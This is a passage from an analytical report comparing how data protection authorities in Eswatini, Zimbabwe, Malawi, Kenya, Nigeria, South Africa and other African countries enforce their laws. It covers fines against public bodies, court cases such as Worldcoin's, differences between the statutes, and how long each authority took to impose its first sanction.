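Eswatini's record is shorter and easier to check. In August 2023 the Eswatini Communications Commission fined the Sincephetelo Motor Vehicle Accident Fund, a public body that compensates people hurt on the roads, E150,000 (about US$8,000), according to a news report that Raji and colleagues cite. The commission made two more decisions in June 2024, neither with a fine, according to case summaries by MZIZI Africa, the publisher of DataHub Africa. It found a violation by the mobile operator MTN Eswatini and issued a warning after a call-centre agent gave a customer's mobile money statement to a third party, a breach the company reported itself. It also issued an enforcement notice to the insurer Liberty Life, which had accidentally disclosed personal data.

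The warning to MTN Eswatini was mild, but it is significant because Eswatini's state telecom company has long held shares in the operator. It is the closest published African example of a telecom regulator disciplining a partly state-owned operator over personal data. Angola's data protection authority, which is separate from its telecom regulator, fined the mobile operator Africell US$150,000 in 2023. The two breaches may have differed in seriousness, so the difference in penalties does not prove that Eswatini's regulator was lenient.

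The commission is also an awkward example of a regulator supervising itself. In 2024 it presented certificates of compliance to 14 organisations, but it had apparently awarded one to itself first, according to Eswatini Positive News' *ESSCOM awards 14 companies with certificates*. In early 2026 it ordered data controllers to send it, by 31 March, a map of the personal data they hold, and warned of possible sanctions.

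Zimbabwe's POTRAZ has reached the inspection stage more recently. Telecompaper reports that its inspections follow a risk-based model, prioritising organisations that hold large or sensitive data collections, including banks, health providers and government. DailyNews' *Potraz launches mandatory data inspections* (2026) describes a crackdown on corporate compliance. Whether the inspections cover government as well as companies matters because Veritas doubts that POTRAZ has any power over ministries. Inspecting a ministry would test that power, especially if the ministry refused to admit the inspectors. Three months is too short a time to judge the results.

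Malawi's regulator, MACRA, was still explaining the data protection law 17 months after it took effect. *Malawi opens dialogue on data protection* (Kunchezera, 2025) describes a workshop in Blantyre for hotels and other tourism businesses, where MACRA's head of data protection, Daniel Chiwoni, said most sectors did not know their obligations. He also wanted parliament to raise the maximum penalty of 20 million kwacha, about US$11,500 at the official exchange rate. Ethiopia's authority was at a similar stage in late 2025, when it previewed its registration portal. Neither regulator appears to have published a data protection sanction.

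### Fines against governments

South Africa has gone furthest. After hackers attacked the justice department's systems in 2021, the Information Regulator ordered the department to renew its lapsed security software licences. The department sent no proof that it had done so, and in July 2023 the regulator fined it R5 million (about US$265,000), even though the regulator's own funding passes through that department. In December 2024 the regulator also fined the basic education department R5 million over the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers. The minister took the dispute to the High Court.

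A smaller case shows more clearly what happens after a fine is announced. Blouberg, a rural municipality, published an employee's personal information on its website. The regulator issued an enforcement notice and then a fine of R500,000, and the municipality complied with neither (Information Regulator, 2026). The regulator had to ask the High Court in Polokwane to turn the fine into a court order, which the court did in April 2026. The judge thought R500,000 was excessive and halved it because only one person was affected, the municipality had taken the information down, and this was its first breach.

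The lilangeni is worth exactly one rand, so the justice department's fine was 33 times the accident fund's. South Africa's economy, however, is about 80 times the size of Eswatini's, so Eswatini's telecom regulator imposed the heavier fine on a public body relative to the economy. South Africa's fine was heavier relative to the legal maximum, at half of the R10 million its regulator may impose. Eswatini's was 0.15% of the E100 million that Gama's *Up to E100 million fine for breaching Data Protection Act* gives as the ceiling for large penalties.

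Both comparisons are rough, and an accident compensation fund is much easier to penalise than a justice ministry. But the Eswatini case weakens the critics' strong claim that a telecom regulator under ministerial influence will never penalise the state. Eswatini's law lets a minister appoint the commission and allows other statutes to override its independence, yet the commission fined a public fund 17 months after the Data Protection Act appeared in the gazette. As far as is known, it has not confronted a ministry or the police.

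Kenya's separate authority has issued hundreds of decisions, but its record against the state is thinner. Its actions in early 2026 included fines on a hospital and on a school that had disclosed a child's examination results in a national newspaper, and an enforcement notice to another school over commercial use of pupils' data, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026). These cases help families who could not afford a lawyer, but they fit the pattern of leniency towards state agencies that Andere and Kathure found.

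Nigeria's data protection commission has challenged bigger companies, but it imposed only US$32.8 million of the US$290 million in Nigerian penalties on Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp. The competition and consumer authority imposed US$220 million and the advertising regulator US$37.5 million. The commission also fined the pay-television company MultiChoice about US$500,000 for what it called "patently intrusive" violations, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026).

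The outcome of enforcement against Nigeria's public bodies is less clear. In 2024 there were reports that someone was selling personal data held by the national identity agency. The government denied the reports, then opened an investigation. Raji and colleagues hoped that the commission would hold the agency to account, as South Africa's regulator had done with the justice department. In early 2026 the commission gave universities and colleges, many of them state institutions, 21 days to prove they complied with the law. It also signed a cooperation agreement with the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecom regulator. Such an agreement can give a separate authority some access to a telecom regulator's knowledge of operators without merging the two.

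### Worldcoin and decisions by software

Kenya has also produced the best-known African case about biometric data. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, offered people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises. In July 2023 crowds queued in Nairobi to take part, and within days the government suspended the project. Kenya's data commissioner had registered the company behind it before the launch, but registration had not stopped the company from collecting scans.

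Katiba Institute, a group that brings constitutional cases, sued, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data under the commissioner's supervision. Tech Hive Advisory reports that the court found the collection unconstitutional and in violation of the Data Protection Act, and that the commissioner later confirmed the data had been deleted. It also reports a separate ruling that the commissioner may decide complaints and impose fines but may not rule on breaches of the constitution.

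The case is therefore weaker evidence for separate authorities than its fame suggests. The commissioner's office supervised the deletion, which would have been hard for a regulator without technical staff, but a judge ordered it after a private group sued. Malawians could bring a similar suit, as their High Court protected phone records on constitutional grounds in the Kimu case.

No African data protection authority housed in a telecom regulator appears to have ruled on an automated decision. Yango's offence was recording people, which would have been illegal whether or not software later analysed the recordings. In December 2023 ARTCI announced a study of how new technologies, including AI, affect personal data, according to DataGuidance. The study could prepare it to rule on automated decisions.

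Separate authorities have also mostly dealt with related questions rather than with automated decisions themselves. Kenya fined two digital lenders in 2023 for abusing borrowers' data, as Nigeria's IT agency had done in 2021, and neither country's sanction depended on whether a credit model was fair. The closest African example is another court case, in which Nigeria's High Court ordered a commercial bank to pay 2.3 million naira for using a customer's data in an automated loan recovery process without adequate verification, according to Tech Hive Advisory. The bank was at fault for feeding unchecked data to the software. A ruling on the decision itself would have to consider how the software weighed the data and whether a person had reviewed the result. The trader in Mutare would bring this kind of question to POTRAZ.

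### What the laws let an authority do

These records differ partly because the statutes differ. Raji and colleagues compared the enforcement rules of 20 African countries, recording whether each law provides for a data protection authority, administrative, financial and criminal sanctions, private claims for compensation, registration and audits, and whether it applies to foreign companies and the state. When the three readers still disagreed after discussion, they left the answer undecided.

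All 20 laws provide for financial and criminal penalties, require some form of registration or notification, and cover government as well as business. They differ in who can impose a penalty and in what a victim can do without going through the authority. The table shows the authorities in the sample that are housed in telecom regulators, along with the three separate authorities above.

| Does the law provide for it? | Côte d'Ivoire | Eswatini | Malawi | Zimbabwe | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
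|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions by the authority itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private claims for compensation | Not found | Yes | Yes | Not found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance audits | Yes | Yes | Not found | Not found | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Application to foreign companies | Not found | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zimbabwe's law comes out weakest. Two of the three readers thought that POTRAZ's power to take a breach to court did not count as an administrative sanction, and Raji and colleagues conclude that the Act provides for none. If they are right, POTRAZ cannot itself fine a bank that misuses data and would have to persuade a court or a prosecutor to act. A low number of fines would therefore reflect the Act as much as the regulator's willingness to impose them. POTRAZ's licensing rules give it some leverage, but the study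 leaves out regulations made under the Acts.

Among the telecom-housed authorities, Eswatini's has the law most like Kenya's and is also the one that has fined a public body. This suggests that statutory powers may matter more than where the authority sits, though one country cannot establish this. Malawi's law also lets its regulator, MACRA, impose sanctions itself, but MACRA has not visibly used that power.

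The study has limits that affect the comparison. It covers laws enacted by March 2024, so it omits Ethiopia, which adopted its law the following month. The researchers relied on translations for Côte d'Ivoire, Benin and Egypt. The study lists São Tomé and Príncipe both among the countries that allow private claims and among those that do not. The researchers also came across no criminal prosecution under any of the 20 laws, but Uganda secured its first conviction in July 2025, and a director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent.

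### Correcting the counts

The Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024) found that, among DPAs worldwide, the number of cases an authority reviews depends heavily on its size and age. Age is easier to correct for, so the table shows the time from when each authority could first act to its earliest recorded sanction. Nigeria is missing because responsibility moved from one body to another.

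| Authority | Starting point | Earliest known sanction | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eswatini (telecom-housed) | Act gazetted, March 2022 | Accident fund, August 2023 | 17 months |
| South Africa (separate) | Enforcement powers, July 2021 | Justice department, July 2023 | 24 months |
| Kenya (separate) | Office opened, November 2020 | Oppo, December 2022 | 25 months |
| Côte d'Ivoire (telecom-housed) | Law passed, June 2013 | Yango, August 2023 | 122 months |
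| Zimbabwe (telecom-housed) | Act in force, March 2022 | None known | 57 months so far |
| Malawi (telecom-housed) | Act in force, June 2024 | None known | 30 months so far |
| Ethiopia (telecom-housed) | Law in force, July 2024 | None known | 29 months so far |

Malawi and Ethiopia have now taken slightly longer than Kenya and South Africa, but the difference is too small to mean much. Zimbabwe has taken more than twice as long. Côte d'Ivoire's ten years may be an overestimate, because there could be an earlier warning in French that no database includes.

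Relative to the size of its economy, Eswatini's enforcement compares well with Kenya's. Kenya's authority made more than 110 decisions in 2025, and Kenya's economy is about 25 times as large as Eswatini's, so an equally active regulator in Eswatini would make four or five decisions a year. Eswatini's commission numbered its two notices of June 2024 as the third and fourth of that year, so it had kept up with that rate by then, if the earlier notices were of the same kind. At Kenya's rate, Malawi would make about ten decisions a year and Ethiopia, whose economy is similar in size to Kenya's, about a hundred. Neither country comes close, though it would be unreasonable to expect Kenya's 2025 rate from an authority in its third year.

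It is mostly impossible to correct for unpaid fines because authorities announce penalties but seldom report what they collected. Blouberg's fine was halved between the announcement and the court order. Meta contested the Nigerian commission's penalty in court before the two sides moved to settle, and MTN had earlier got its telecom fine reduced by more than two thirds. Adding up announced fines would make the authorities with the largest initial demands look like the strongest enforcers.

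This evidence comes from eight countries, five where the telecom regulator houses the data protection authority and three where the authority is separate. Published records show sanctions by only two of the five telecom regulators. Most of the evidence that such a regulator can penalise the state comes from the accident fund's case in Eswatini, which one official could have chosen to settle quietly. The three separate authorities are also in some of Africa's largest economies, where the courts and press take an interest in data protection. Even so, *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* describes enforcement as inconsistent and hindered by limited capacity, fragmented regulation and low public awareness, so these authorities are not clear examples of success.

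### Whether registration is only the first stage

Defenders of MACRA or the Ethiopian authority can fairly object that every new regulator starts by explaining the law and compiling a register. France's experience supports this argument. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, is one of Europe's oldest, dating from 1978, but it had no power to impose fines for its first 26 years, until a law of August 2004, according to CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Observers now judge African authorities by their fines after three years.

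France's parliament had to change the law before the CNIL could fine anyone. Senegal's separate authority, the CDP, dates from a 2008 law and has changed less over time. In the third quarter of 2025, its inspectors were checking declarations and requests for authorisation, such as those for video surveillance and staff records, according to the CDP's *Avis Trimestriel* (2025). A year later requests for authorisation were rising, and allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) describes the authority as tightening its control over companies and digital finance. Much of its published work still concerns what organisations file. Cape Verde's separate commission had followed a similar path; it has issued many authorisations and published no fines.

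Registration can crowd out enforcement under either model, and does not lead to enforcement by itself. Tanzania's separate commission is now trying to move from registration to enforcement. The minister told data controllers to register by 8 April 2026 and told the commission to prepare audits to begin straight after. A smaller French-speaking country can also go beyond registration. Mali's separate authority fined a company 5 million CFA francs (about US$9,000) in 2025 for obstructing an inspection of an illegal camera system, Tech Hive Advisory reports.

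Côte d'Ivoire falls between these cases. Its regulator approved Cargill's data processing in 2015 and ordered Yango to delete recordings in 2023, and its 2024 newsletter describes inspections as an ordinary part of its work. In July 2026 it launched Certinum, a platform built by a private company to help organisations comply, according to allAfrica's *Cote d'Ivoire* (2026). A telecom regulator can therefore move beyond paperwork, though this one took about a decade.

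The stages can overlap, as they did in Kenya. The commissioner there began registering data controllers in 2022 and fined Oppo that December, when many organisations had still not registered. MACRA could do the same with a single complaint, because it can already order compensation and impose a penalty. POTRAZ may first need parliament to let it impose fines.
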